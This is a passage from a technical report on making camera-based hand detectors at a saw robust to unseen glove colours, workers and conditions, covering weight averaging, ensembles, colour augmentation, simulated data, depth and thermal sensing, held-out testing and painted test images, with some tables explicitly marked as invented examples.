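An equal mix was the most dependable remedy that Medeiros and colleagues tested. On disturbed images, it beat full fine-tuning in all six combinations of three detectors and two datasets, by 0.03 to 0.19. Freezing the backbone beat full fine-tuning in three combinations, and training the output layers first did so in only two.

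An equal mix of weights isn't always best. Under altered contrast, it scored only 0.106, while a mix that gave the fine-tuned weights a 20% share scored 0.506 and still reached 0.939 on undisturbed images. Trying several values of λ takes little compute, but the comparison is only useful if the test images include the conditions that matter.

Bui and colleagues had similar success with a mix of one quarter pretrained and three quarters fine-tuned weights. It improved the boxing of other objects in every combination they tried and lowered mAP on the new task by at most 0.025. They found no general rule for how many layers to freeze. Training more layers led to larger losses for YOLOX but smaller losses for RF-DETR.

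Freezing can also fail because many detectors contain normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the features that pass through them. Unless the developer switches this updating off, the averages keep adapting to the factory images even when all the weights are fixed. Bui and colleagues found that supposedly frozen backbones in their own experiments were still changing for this reason. In the one detector where they compared the options, moving the averages back towards their pretrained values preserved more of the ability to box other objects than recalculating them from the new images, which is the usual advice.

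Averaging is also harder for hands than for pedestrians, because the COCO model has an output for "person" but none for "hand". A developer could first train only a new output layer for hands, save that version, and average it with the fully fine-tuned one, since both would then have an output for hands. The evidence for averaging comes from infrared images and everyday objects, so the developer would still need to test it on gloves.

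### Which source data helps with hands

Protecting pretrained features helps only if the model learned something useful about the plant from the original images. Jalayer and colleagues compared four sources of training data for marking hands pixel by pixel.

| Training data | Annotated images | Setting and camera | Gloves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoHands | 4,800 real | Everyday scenes, camera on the head | No |
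| Ego2Hands | 2,000 real | Everyday scenes, camera on the head | No |
| HADR | 117,000 synthetic | Industrial, fixed camera above | No |
| HAGS | 1,728 real | Robot work, fixed cameras above and at the side | Yes |

They trained a deep ensemble on each dataset. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately and whose outputs are averaged. Each ensemble had four networks, two from each of two common designs. Every ensemble reached an overlap above 0.80 with the true hand area on held-out images from its own dataset.

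They recorded at the robot arm with two cameras, one on the operator's head and one at the side. They kept 1,871 frames that differed enough from one another, out of 34,577 per camera, and labelled 20 per camera for each of eight conditions.

A condition counted as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training dataset did not contain it. Gloves were therefore OOD for every ensemble except the one trained on HAGS, and a second operator was OOD for every ensemble except the one trained on EgoHands. Motion blur and rare gestures, such as interlocked fingers, were OOD for all four ensembles.

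The software also used the ensemble to flag images as untrustworthy. It averaged the entropy, the per-pixel measure of uncertainty described earlier, over all the pixels that the ensemble had marked as hand. It flagged an image if this average exceeded the upper quartile for the held-out images plus 1.5 times their interquartile range. Each cell below gives the overlap and then the share of images flagged.

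| Test condition | EgoHands | Ego2Hands | HADR | HAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, bare hands | 0.361, 0% | 0.318, 2% | 0.419, 0% | 0.479, 0% |
| One operator, gloves | 0.184, 20% | 0.171, 11% | 0.279, 45% | 0.465, 0% |
| Two operators, bare hands | 0.306, 8% | 0.202, 27% | 0.349, 61% | 0.362, 75% |
| Two operators, gloves | 0.115, 41% | 0.105, 65% | 0.201, 92% | 0.346, 65% |
| Two operators, rare gestures | 0.052, 51% | 0.069, 37% | 0.148, 99% | 0.238, 98% |
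| Motion blur | 0.103, 4% | 0.115, 3% | 0.239, 17% | 0.278, 50% |

The overlap fell from above 0.80 to below 0.50 even with one bare-handed operator, a condition that counted as in-distribution for all four. The robot cell, its tools and its cameras were themselves a distribution shift. A condition that is on the list and in the training data can still look quite different at the plant.

The ensembles trained on industrial data did better in every condition. However, the team tested the EgoHands and Ego2Hands ensembles on head-camera images and the HADR and HAGS ensembles on side-camera images, so part of the gap may come from the viewpoint. Comparing HADR with HAGS is fairer because both ensembles were tested on the same images. The HAGS ensemble did better every time, though it was trained on 1,728 real images and the HADR ensemble on 117,000 synthetic ones. Jalayer and colleagues attribute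 this to HAGS's real photographs, gloves and side views, which resemble the test images.

Jalayer and colleagues regard the warning as a practical safety layer, and for the HAGS ensemble it flagged between half and nearly all of the out-of-distribution images. But when one operator put on gloves, the EgoHands ensemble lost about half its overlap, and the warning flagged only one in five of those images.

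Averaging several networks helps when they disagree. If the four members give a pixel probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for "hand", the average is 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum. But all four were trained on images of the same bare hands, so they may all miss a glove. If each gives a gloved pixel a probability of 0.02, the average is also 0.02, and the ensemble is wrong with high confidence. The flag would not be triggered in any case, because it excludes pixels that the ensemble marks as background.

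The flag also responds to unfamiliar images more than to bad results. The HAGS ensemble had an overlap of 0.346 on two gloved operators, and the software flagged 65% of those images. The EgoHands ensemble had only a slightly higher overlap, 0.361, on one bare-handed operator, but the software flagged none of those images.

### Detectors that take a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector converts a prompt such as "gloved hand" into features and looks for image regions whose features match. A developer can therefore try it on a new glove without adding an output layer or collecting training images.

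Tests on other unusual objects suggest both promise and risk in using open-vocabulary detectors. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used 179 real street photographs, each with one labelled object lying on the road. Faster R-CNN missed 142 of the objects at a very low confidence threshold of 0.1. The table shows the number of objects that two open-vocabulary detectors missed at the same threshold.

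| Prompt | Missed by Grounding DINO | Missed by YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 157 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 46 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 170 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 139 |

With its best prompt in the table, Grounding DINO missed fewer than one object in ten, but it also drew 2,033 false boxes, about 11 per photograph. Some of those boxes may have been on real objects that nobody had labelled. Replacing "object" with "obstacle" in the same phrase raised YOLO-World's misses from 46 to 170.

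Mütze and colleagues also painted thousands of invented objects into the scenes. An object's position affected detection more than what the object was, and certain scenes almost always led to misses. At a saw, the tester should therefore move the glove over the whole table, including the area next to the blade.

"Gloved hand" is more specific than these prompts and may work better or worse. It might miss bare hands, while "glove" might also match an empty glove on the table. The plant should record the exact wording with the software version and repeat the glove tests whenever anyone changes it.

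Fine-tuning an open-vocabulary detector can make it worse at detecting objects outside the fine-tuning data. After Bui and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of OWLv2, its score for finding and correctly naming other COCO objects fell from 0.556 to 0.072. When they trained only two of its vision layers, it could still box nearly all of those objects. *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting* (2025) avoids the problem by adapting only the text side and leaving all the original weights unchanged.

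Another option is to train a detector on top of a large general-purpose image model, or backbone, whose weights stay frozen. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector built this way that set a new record on COCO. Its lead was especially clear on COCO-O, which shows the same categories under six kinds of distribution shift. These results are a good reason to try a frozen backbone, but they aren't evidence about gloves, because neither dataset has a category for hands.

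Large models also take longer to process each image. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels another 20 cm in every extra tenth of a second, so a more robust detector could still stop the blade too late. The four-member ensemble of Jalayer and colleagues processed 38 images a second, or about 26 milliseconds per image, on a powerful desktop graphics card. A buyer should ask for the processing time on the computer that will control the saw.

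### A test with an unseen glove colour

Bhardwaj and colleagues did not train a detector from scratch for comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. A buyer can ask the supplier to measure what each contributes.

The supplier trains three versions of the same detector on the same photographs, which show bare hands and yellow gloves but no blue gloves. The first version keeps the pretrained backbone frozen and trains only a new output layer. It stands in for the pretrained model, which has no "hand" output. The second version is fully fine-tuned. The third starts from random weights and trains for longer because it has more to learn.

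The tester then photographs 300 hands in yellow gloves and 300 in blue ones, with the same people, poses, boards and lamps. Each version gets the threshold at which it causes one false stop per 1,000 images without hands. Otherwise a version could look better merely because it draws more boxes. The results might look like this invented example:

| Version | Recall, yellow gloves | Recall, blue gloves |
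|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, new output layer only | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned version found many more blue gloves than the one trained from scratch, so pretraining helped here. But fine-tuning lowered recall on blue gloves by 0.11 while it improved the result on yellow ones. The supplier should try averaging the first two versions. If all three had done badly on blue gloves, averaging would recover little, and the supplier would need another backbone or photographs of blue gloves.

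With 300 hands per version, a difference of 0.11 is about three times its standard error of 0.035. This assumes 300 separate hand positions, because 300 consecutive frames of one hand would show little more than a single photograph. The supplier should also repeat the training with a few random seeds, because two versions trained in the same way can perform quite differently on gloves.

The blue gloves no longer count as unseen once the supplier has used them to choose between versions or to set λ. The buyer should keep back another colour, such as green, and test only the final version on it.

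## Training for glove colours the data lack

Suppose the training photographs show bare hands and yellow gloves, and the plant is about to buy blue ones. The developer can recolour the existing photographs in software, add simulated hands, photograph the new gloves, or install a sensor that depends less on colour. Recolouring requires changing a line in a settings file, while installing a new sensor can mean rebuilding the camera system.

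### Hue, saturation and brightness jitter

Training software usually alters each photograph a little, at random, every time it feeds it to the model. Developers call this data augmentation. Colour jitter is the form of augmentation that changes three properties of every pixel:

- hue, the position on the colour circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°
- saturation, the vividness of the colour, which is zero for white, grey and black
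- brightness, which image software often labels "value"

Ultralytics sets the default hue range to 0.015, and an older copy of the YOLOv8 settings on DagsHub lists the same value. This value is a fraction of the full hue circle, so the hue shifts by at most 0.015 × 360° = 5.4° in either direction.

| Property | Default | Random change | Effect on a yellow glove at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.015 | Shift of up to 5.4° | 55° to 65°, still yellow |
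| Saturation | 0.7 | Multiplied by 0.3 to 1.7 | Paler or more vivid |
| Brightness | 0.4 | Multiplied by 0.6 to 1.4 | Darker or lighter |

At the default setting, a blue glove with a hue of 220° would stay between about 215° and 225°. Orange lies near 30°, which is 170° away by the shorter route around the hue circle, more than thirty times the default range. To turn a blue glove orange, the developer would have to raise the setting to at least 170/360 = 0.47. Turning the yellow gloves blue would require a shift of 160°, or a setting of 0.44.

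The default colour augmentation suits changes in lighting rather than new glove colours. Ultralytics gives the example of a banana that looks yellower in bright sun and greener indoors. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their saw detectors with the standard YOLOv8n augmentation settings, and the baseline still did much worse on gloves.

The effect of a hue setting also depends on the software version. According to a comment in the Ultralytics code, releases up to 8.3.78 multiplied the hue instead of adding to it. In those releases, the default setting shifted a yellow glove's hue by less than 1°. A setting of 0.5 could shift it only to hues between 30° (orange) and 90° (yellowish green), whereas the current code can reach any hue at that setting. The notes for release 8.3.83 report further changes to the colour jitter (Ultralytics, 2025). A supplier who promises "strong colour augmentation"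 should therefore name the release as well as the setting.

A less obvious weakness of a wide hue range is that the shift applies to the whole image. If a yellow glove at 60° lies on a brown wooden board at 30°, a shift of 160° gives a blue glove at 220° on a greenish-blue board at 190°, so the detector still gets no training image of a blue glove on brown wood. Another Ultralytics option, off by default, has the same weakness. It swaps the red and blue values of every pixel, which turns a blue glove with red, green and blue values of 30, 100 and 220 orange (220, 100 and 30) but also turns brown wood blue.

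The developer can avoid this by recolouring only the hand, which requires a mask that marks its pixels. Bhardwaj and colleagues made such masks for their painted images by using a text-prompted detector to find the hand and a second model to trace its outline, and people corrected the failures. With these masks, a short program could give one yellow glove a dozen colours on the same board.

White, grey and black gloves have almost no saturation, so changing the hue does nothing and multiplying the saturation does very little. The program has to set their hue and saturation directly. The default saturation range also can't turn a yellow glove white, only make it paler.

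Recolouring also leaves everything except colour unchanged. A bare hand tinted blue still has creases and nails, so a detector that relies on those will miss a real blue glove. Some inspection systems also need colour to detect defects. If heat damage shows up as a blue tint on steel, a wide hue shift can give a good part the colour of a damaged one while it is still labelled "OK".

### Removing colour altogether

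A developer could instead convert every image to grey, both in training and in use, so that the detector cannot learn skin colour at all. The usual conversion is

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

The following colours are invented:

| Surface | Red, green, blue | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow glove | 220, 200, 50 | 189 |
| Pale board | 215, 180, 130 | 185 |
| Blue glove | 30, 100, 220 | 93 |
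| Brown board | 150, 80, 40 | 96 |

In greyscale, the change from yellow to blue gloves becomes a change from light to dark, which can still confuse the detector. The blue glove is easy to see against brown wood in colour, but its grey level differs from the board's by only 3 out of 255. Its outline is visible only where there is a shadow or a seam.

Detectors already often miss hands that resemble their background. *Towards Interpretable and Robust Hand Detection via Pixel-wise Prediction* (2020) lists hands close to the background in colour or shape among its detector's main failures. Sharma and colleagues warn that colour-blind training discards useful information and may generalise less well.

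Removing colour from an image does not remove the other effects of a glove. *AirGlove* (Cui, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested hand trackers on four gloves with built-in sensors or markers. One tracker, MEgATrack, was designed for monochrome cameras and trained on more than two million images of bare hands. Its average error in locating points on the hand was 16.7 mm on bare hands and between 21.5 and 74.0 mm on the gloves. If the tracker does not use colour, hue cannot have caused this increase in error. The size of the increase does not apply to work gloves at a saw, because sensor gloves are bulkier.

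Converting only some of the training images to grey is a milder option, because the detector can still use colour when it helps. Ultralytics converts about one image in a hundred if a common add-on package is installed.

### Simulated hands with random colours

Domain randomisation replaces photographs with computer-generated scenes whose colours, textures and lights change at random. The scenes look unrealistic on purpose. If hands appear in every colour and pattern, colour no longer helps to identify them, and the model has to rely more on shape. Simulation also provides the exact outline of every hand, so nobody has to label the images.

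Grushko and colleagues used this method in 2023 to build HADR, a dataset of 117,000 images for finding hands in cluttered industrial workplaces. They generated each image in four steps:

1. The program placed up to two hands in front of a simulated camera. It moved them through the whole field of view in steps of 20 mm, because many older datasets show hands mainly in the centre.
2. It added tools, geometric shapes and sometimes a human body without hands, so that the model would learn to ignore them.
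3. It gave the hands, objects and background random textures, and lit the scene with one to four directional lamps and a general light.
4. It saved a colour image, a depth image with the distance to each point, and the outline of each hand.

They started with two kinds of network, using weights pretrained on the real photographs in COCO, and trained them further on these images alone. They then tested the networks on 706 real images from a cluttered workplace, with red, green, white and yellow work gloves. The table shows results for one of the networks, Mask R-CNN, with three kinds of input, and for Google's MediaPipe.

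| Model and input | mAP@0.5:0.95 | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, colour | 0.525 | 0.087 |
| Mask R-CNN, colour and depth | 0.455 | 0.158 |
| Mask R-CNN, depth | 0.372 | 0.126 |
| MediaPipe | 0.181 | 0.084 |

The study's best mAP, 52.5 AP, came from colour alone. Grushko and colleagues had expected depth to help and call the result somewhat surprising. They suspect that simulated depth images differ too much from real ones.

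The models rank differently on probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which takes confidence scores into account and penalises misses and false boxes directly, whereas false boxes have little effect on mAP. Colour with depth had the best PDQ, and colour alone was hardly better than MediaPipe. A buyer who chose by mAP would have picked the version with the worst PDQ of the three. Grushko and colleagues found the best threshold for each model on the test images, so all the PDQ values are somewhat too high.

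The lead over MediaPipe in mAP probably overstates the benefit of random colours. MediaPipe outputs 21 points on the hand, and the team drew a box around them. That box may be tighter than the outline of a gloved hand, which would lower MediaPipe's score under the strict overlap requirements. The same networks trained on other public hand datasets reached at most 0.299, but those datasets also differ from HADR in camera position and clutter, so the gap can't be attributed to colour alone.

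Grushko and colleagues assume that MediaPipe detected red and yellow gloves more readily than green ones because those colours are closer to skin colour. This is plausible, but they judged the difference by eye and did not test the explanation. The green gloves may also have differed in fabric or appeared against backgrounds that made them harder to see.

### Real gloves in a glovebox

Sharma and colleagues built HAGS (Hand and Glove Segmentation) because they doubted that simulated industrial images carry over to real work. They recorded ten people in 191 videos, about nine hours of footage, from above and from the side. Half the videos show gloves and half show bare hands. Two people labelled each selected frame, and their outlines overlapped by 0.957 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

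The team trained two small networks on HADR or one of two other industrial datasets, then fine-tuned them on different shares of HAGS. Pretraining on these datasets never gave better results than training on HAGS from the start, and HADR did poorly although it was the largest. Results varied considerably between runs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that networks small enough for real-time use might have learned more from a well-chosen part of HADR than from all of it.

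They also reversed the usual glove problem by training only on gloved hands. One network's overlap with the true hand area was 0.80 on the gloved hands of a person left out of training, but 0.57 on bare hands, even though the training had included colour jitter. When the team kept the gloves but replaced the background with unrelated pictures, the overlap fell to 0.56. A developer who adds photographs of a new glove therefore has to keep photographs of bare hands in the training set and vary the boards under the hands.

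### Whether the two studies conflict

Grushko and colleagues report success with simulated images and Sharma and colleagues report failure with the same images, but they asked different questions.

| | HADR's own test | HADR in the glovebox test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can simulated images replace photographs of the workplace? | Do they still help once such photographs are available? |
| Compared with | Other public datasets and MediaPipe | Training on the glovebox photographs alone |
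| Networks | Larger, pretrained on COCO | Small, for real-time use |
| Task | Find each hand | Find left and right hands separately |
| Setting | A workplace and camera like those simulated | A shiny metal box, seen from above and the side |

The two results are compatible, because simulated images may be better than photographs from somewhere else and still be worse than photographs from the plant itself. The task may also have put HADR at a disadvantage. The software creates its left hands by mirroring right ones and gives both the same label, so the labels don't teach a network to tell left from right, as the glovebox task requires.

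HAGS did better than HADR in the robot-arm test by Jalayer and colleagues, but the test images resembled HAGS in camera angle and setting, so HAGS may not have the same advantage for a saw.

Neither dataset has yet been shown to help with an unseen glove colour. HAGS contains one brand of white glove, and the published HADR scores pool four colours. A developer with no photographs of gloves can reasonably start with HADR or painted images. Once the plant can photograph its own gloves, simulated hands are worth keeping only if a model trained with them performs better than one trained without them.

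### Photographing the new glove

A few hundred real photographs show the detector the glove's fabric, cuff and thickness as well as its colour. If three people each hold 100 poses over several boards, and labelling takes a minute per photograph, the work might take two days. The saw can be switched off because the photographs only need to show hands near the blade.

The photographs should include worn and washed pairs. Sharma and colleagues note that glovebox gloves yellow with age, and a blue work glove may fade to grey. The developer should also split the images by person or recording session, as Cui and colleagues did, before choosing which to train on. Otherwise, neighbouring video frames can end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

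This approach solves the problem for one glove, and the next purchase starts it again. Cui and colleagues tried to reduce the repeated effort by training on three gloves and adapting the tracker to a fourth. Their method, AirGlove, adds a second network that tries to tell from the tracker's features which glove is in the image. The tracker receives a penalty unless that network is reduced to guessing:

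penalty = −(1/G) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_G) − log G.

G is the number of gloves, and p₁ to p_G are the probabilities that the second network assigns to them. With three gloves, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.51, and equal probabilities give 0. The features therefore lose the information that distinguishes the gloves, while a separate term in the training objective keeps the information about the hand's position.

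AirGlove did better than an ordinary tracker given the same starting data, whether the team fine-tuned on 20% or all of the images of the new glove. But even 20% of the smallest set was nearly 20,000 video frames. Whether the method would help a hand detector with 300 photographs is unknown. AirGlove also needs starting images of several different gloves, so a plant that has photographed only yellow ones can't use it.

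### Depth, thermal cameras and fixed lighting

A depth camera measures distance, so glove colour affects it much less than it affects an ordinary camera. In ten example hands from the HADR test, Mask R-CNN found six with colour alone, nine with depth alone and all ten with both. The versions that used both colour and depth also performed best on white gloves and on hands that blended into the background.

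A system that uses depth can also miss a hand. HADR stores distances from 0.2 to 1.0 m in 256 levels, or about 3 mm per level. A flat hand 25 mm thick differs from the table by about eight levels, but so does a 25 mm offcut, and a hand beside a board of the same thickness may merge with it in the depth image.

Depth cameras also leave holes where they get no reading, such as behind an edge. Grushko and colleagues filled these holes with software, and in areas free of obstacles they used a stored image of the scene. This could be dangerous at a saw, because if a shiny or very dark glove returned no reading, the software might fill the gap with empty table. A safer rule is to treat missing depth near the blade as a possible hand and stop the saw.

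Sharma and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that models given both colour and depth images may still rely too much on colour. A developer can check for this by blanking out the colour image and measuring how many hands the model still detects.

A thermal camera records heat, so a blue and a yellow glove of the same fabric look alike. Thick gloves are harder to detect because their outer surface may be hardly warmer than the board. On a hot day, the table, the workpiece and the hand can all be at nearly the same temperature. Such changes in contrast could make a detector fail. Medeiros and colleagues fine-tuned an infrared pedestrian detector whose score fell to zero when the contrast of the images changed.

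Fixed lighting is cheaper. A hood and constant lamps keep out the sun and stop a glove's apparent colour from changing during the day, but a glove in a new colour will still look different from those in the training data. Near-infrared lamps with a matching camera filter can reduce that difference, because many dyes that look different to people reflect near-infrared light similarly. Some black pigments absorb it, so black gloves need a separate test. A detector trained only under such lamps may also fail as soon as one burns out, but a dead lamp, unlike a missed glove, is a fault that a current sensor can report.

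### When to stop adding colours

Each extra glove colour costs time, and at some point it no longer helps with colours outside the training set. The developer can find that point by keeping one colour back, here green, and adding the others one at a time:

1. Buy the same model of glove in several colours and photograph each with the same people, poses, boards and lamps.
2. Train with one colour, then two, then three, keeping the total number of gloved images and the length of training constant. Otherwise a gain may come from having more images or training longer.
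3. Repeat each training run with at least three random seeds.
4. Set the threshold of every version to the same rate of false stops, and measure recall on the green gloves and on bare hands.
5. Stop when two additions in a row bring no clear gain on green, provided that recall on bare hands has not fallen.

The results might look like this invented example, with 1,200 gloved training images in every round and 400 green-gloved hands in the test:

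| Colours in training | Images per colour | Mean recall on green | Worst of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1,200 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| + red | 600 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| + blue | 400 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| + white | 300 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| + black | 240 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

A recall of 0.90 measured on 400 separate hand positions has a standard error of 0.015. The gain of 0.02 from white gloves could easily be chance, and black gloves added nothing, so the developer stops adding colours.

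The order in which colours are added can mislead the developer. Blue brought the largest gain, perhaps because it was the first vivid colour far from skin tones. If white and black had come directly after red, the curve might have flattened at 0.72 and the developer would have stopped too early. It is therefore worth repeating the series in a different order and with a different colour held back, including white or black, which hue shifts cannot imitate.

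If recall levels off at 0.90, the system still misses one green glove in ten. If the misses occur mostly on certain boards or in certain poses, the developer needs photographs of those. If they are spread evenly, the next step is to add green gloves in small batches, say 50 images at a time, and record how recall rises. Cui and colleagues did something similar, drawing five random samples at each size so that the result would not depend on one lucky selection. The number of images at which recall reaches the target is an estimate of how many photographs the plant will need each time it buys a new glove. Because green has by then influenced the training, the acceptance test needs a colour that was not used during development.

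## Testing the detector on conditions outside its training data

To find out how the detector copes with a new glove colour, worker or shift, a plant must keep all images of it out of the training data. Many developers instead test on a random share of their photographs, which can give much better results than the detector will achieve in use.

### Why a random split flatters the detector

Suppose a camera records the saw for ten minutes at twelve images a second, which gives 7,200 frames. The developer picks a fifth of them at random as test images. About 96% of these test frames then have a neighbour in the training set, taken a twelfth of a second earlier or later, with the same hand, glove, board and light. A detector could therefore pass the test by memorising the recording.

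Wildlife researchers face the same problem with camera traps, which are fixed in place like a camera above a saw and photograph one spot for months or years. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) calls it unsafe to split these images randomly into training and test sets, because one animal often triggers a burst of nearly identical frames and the background never changes.

Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured how the split between training and validation images affects object detectors. They split each image collection twice, once at random and once with similar images kept in the same set, then tested the detectors from both splits on separate images. The table shows the mAP of YOLOv8n, the model that Bhardwaj and colleagues used at the saw.

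| Images | Split | Validation mAP | Test mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | Random | 0.800 | 0.615 |
| Wheat heads | Similar images together | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| Streets seen from drones | Random | 0.380 | 0.291 |
| Streets seen from drones | Similar images together | 0.306 | 0.292 |
| Blood cells | Random | 0.924 | 0.856 |
| Blood cells | Similar images together | 0.872 | 0.875 |

Grouping the images made the forecast more accurate but did not make the detectors much better, since the test scores hardly depend on the split. For wheat, the forecast was still too high, probably because the test images came from regions missing from both training and validation.

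Training on the first part of a recording and testing on the rest keeps most neighbouring frames in the same set, but the people, gloves and lamps are the same in both. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits for a model that separates the surface colours in an image from the lighting. The model scored 17.65 dB with a random split, 17.28 dB when the split was between earlier and later frames, and 16.16 dB on new scenes. Splitting by time lowered the score by only a quarter as much as testing on new scenes did.

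The difference can also be small. In a study of satellite images, *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), the average AUROC over five runs was 0.916 with random splits and 0.899 when all images of a scene stayed together. The difference varied so much between runs that it could be chance. Over 30 runs the averages were 0.913 and 0.903, and the random split gave the higher score in 20 of them. A developer can't know without testing how much a random split will inflate a particular detector's score, but testing with both splits takes little work.

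### Holding out whole conditions

The tester chooses a condition, such as blue gloves, and removes every image that contains it from training and validation. The developer trains the detector on the rest, and the tester measures recall on the blue gloves alone. They then repeat this for other colours, for individual workers and for whole shifts. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Test images | Recall |
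|---|---|
| Random frames from the training recordings | 0.98 |
| New shift, known workers and gloves | 0.95 |
| New worker, known gloves | 0.93 |
| New glove colour, known workers | 0.71 |

Recall averages 0.86 across the three held-out conditions. Reporting only that average would hide the detector's weakness on new glove colours, so the report has to give the recall for each condition.

Holding out a condition tests its effect only if it varies independently of the other conditions in the recordings. If the only night-shift worker always wears blue gloves, holding out blue also holds out that worker and the night shift, so any of the three could have caused the misses. The recordings should therefore show each worker wearing every glove colour.

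Images need to stay in the same set, training or test, as the collection grows. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes an archive in which 26,864 groups of images kept their earlier assignment to training or testing, and only the 493 new groups needed one. A plant can do the same by assigning each recording session to one set and keeping it there. Otherwise, an image used to train last year's detector may appear in this year's test.

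The buyer should also keep the acceptance images away from the supplier. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that every look at the test result can influence the next model, threshold or choice of what to report.

### SemProbe, a tool for painting in a condition

Holding out a condition requires photographs of it, and some conditions are rare or dangerous to record. Steckhan and colleagues, from BAuA and Fraunhofer IPA, published SemProbe in May 2026 to paint such conditions into existing photographs. A session has five steps:

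1. The tester uploads one or more photographs from the machine's camera.
2. The tester marks the region to change, either with a brush or by typing a prompt such as "hand" and letting two other models find and outline it.
3. The tester selects a factor and level, such as a cut-resistant hand covering, from a catalogue based on the operating conditions list, or writes a new prompt.
4. An image generator, FLUX.2 [klein], redraws the marked region. It runs on a single consumer graphics card, so the photographs don't have to leave the plant.
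5. The detector runs on the new image, and SemProbe displays the boxes and confidence scores next to those for the original.

SemProbe saves the images and results of each session so that another tester can check them later. The losses in recall quoted earlier for painted sawdust, gloves and low light come from a YOLOv10 detector trained on overhead images of a saw table. The results table also gives the changes in precision.

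| Painted condition | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-resistant hand covering | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Motion blur | −0.01 | −0.01 |

If the detector had found 90 of 100 hands in the original photographs, it would find 63 with the cut-resistant covering and 51 in heavy sawdust. The 90 is an assumption, because the paper reports only the changes. It also omits the number of images, so readers cannot tell how precise the figures are. A recall of 0.63 would have a margin of error of about ±0.13 if measured on 50 hands, and about ±0.03 on 1,000.

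The fall in precision suggests that sawdust also added false boxes. Suppose the detector had drawn 10 false boxes alongside the 90 correct ones, giving a precision of 0.90. If sawdust only removed correct boxes, precision would fall to 51/61 = 0.84. A fall of 0.26 would require about 29 false boxes. Some of these might be badly placed boxes on real hands.

Tests with noise, blur or altered contrast, like the 14 disturbances applied to infrared pedestrians in an earlier example, have some advantages over painted images. Software can repeat them exactly and increase them step by step, and the hand stays where it was, so the original box remains correct. But Steckhan and colleagues object that these changes have little to do with the gloves, sawdust and glare that a saw detector will meet. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*,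 note that changes to individual pixels rarely resemble anything in the field except a malfunctioning camera. A supplier's good score on such a benchmark is therefore some evidence of how the detector will cope with an ageing sensor or a shaky mount, but almost none of how it will cope with a new glove.

### When a painted image is a bad test

A detector may miss a painted hand because it can't handle the condition or because the painting went wrong. Riccio and Tonella define a valid test image as one that a person who knows the field can confidently label. They had 220 people judge images from five generators built to make classifiers fail. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, but they agreed with people only 78% of the time, and some valid images no longer matched their original label. The generators are older and simpler than FLUX.2, so these percentages don't apply to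 painted gloves, but painted images can also be invalid or no longer match their labels.

**The hand may have moved.** Bhardwaj and colleagues compared 21 points on each hand before and after painting. The points moved by 22% of the hand's diagonal on average, while the usual limit for an unchanged pose is 5%. That is 44 mm on a hand with a 200 mm diagonal. The true movement is probably smaller, because MediaPipe located the points and is less reliable on gloved hands. Any real movement would make the original box less accurate.

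**The edit may leave a visible seam.** The same team compared edge strength in a narrow strip along the border of each box. A ratio of 1 means no added edge. The average was 1.088, and a minority of values were clearly higher. The strip follows the rectangular box, but the painting ends near the outline of the hand, so part of the seam may lie outside the strip.

The image generator could cover a hand with so much sawdust that nobody would recognise it. The image would still be labelled "hand", so the test would record a miss that no camera-based detector could have avoided.

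The checks should therefore begin with two or three people who look at each painted image without the old box, say whether they see a hand and, if so, draw a new box around it. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) measures how often reviewers confirm the original label, how often they are unsure and how well they agree with one another. A tester can use the same three measures and discard every image the reviewers are unsure about, as long as nobody knows which images the detector missed.

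Reviewers can judge whether a hand is visible in an image, but not whether editing has left traces in it. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people identified only 63.8% of inpainted images as edited. Inpainting can also leave faint traces outside the region it was meant to change.

As a control edit, the tester has the generator redraw a bare hand as a bare hand, which shows how much the redrawing alone lowers recall. Suppose recall is 0.95 on the originals, 0.85 on the redrawn bare hands and 0.60 on the painted gloves. Redrawing then accounts for 0.10 of the 0.35 loss, and only the remaining 0.25 can be due to the glove.

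Running a second detector on the same generated pictures also helps show whether the picture or the detector is at fault. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen generated pictures of cars with 16 random seeds for each combination of colour, angle and background. One detector misidentified a yellow sports car on a grey background every time, while another never did, so the pictures were probably not at fault. With a black sports car on a blue background, all five detectors failed in 83% to 98% of cases. Such agreement suggests a bad picture but doesn't prove it, because two hand detectors trained on bare hands could both miss a real glove as well as a perfectly generated one.

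The choice of generator also matters. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four generators on wildlife photographs, and two of them often produced unrealistic or incomplete results. One of those two was FLUX.1-dev, which is from an earlier series than the model in SemProbe.

### Confirming a probe with real photographs

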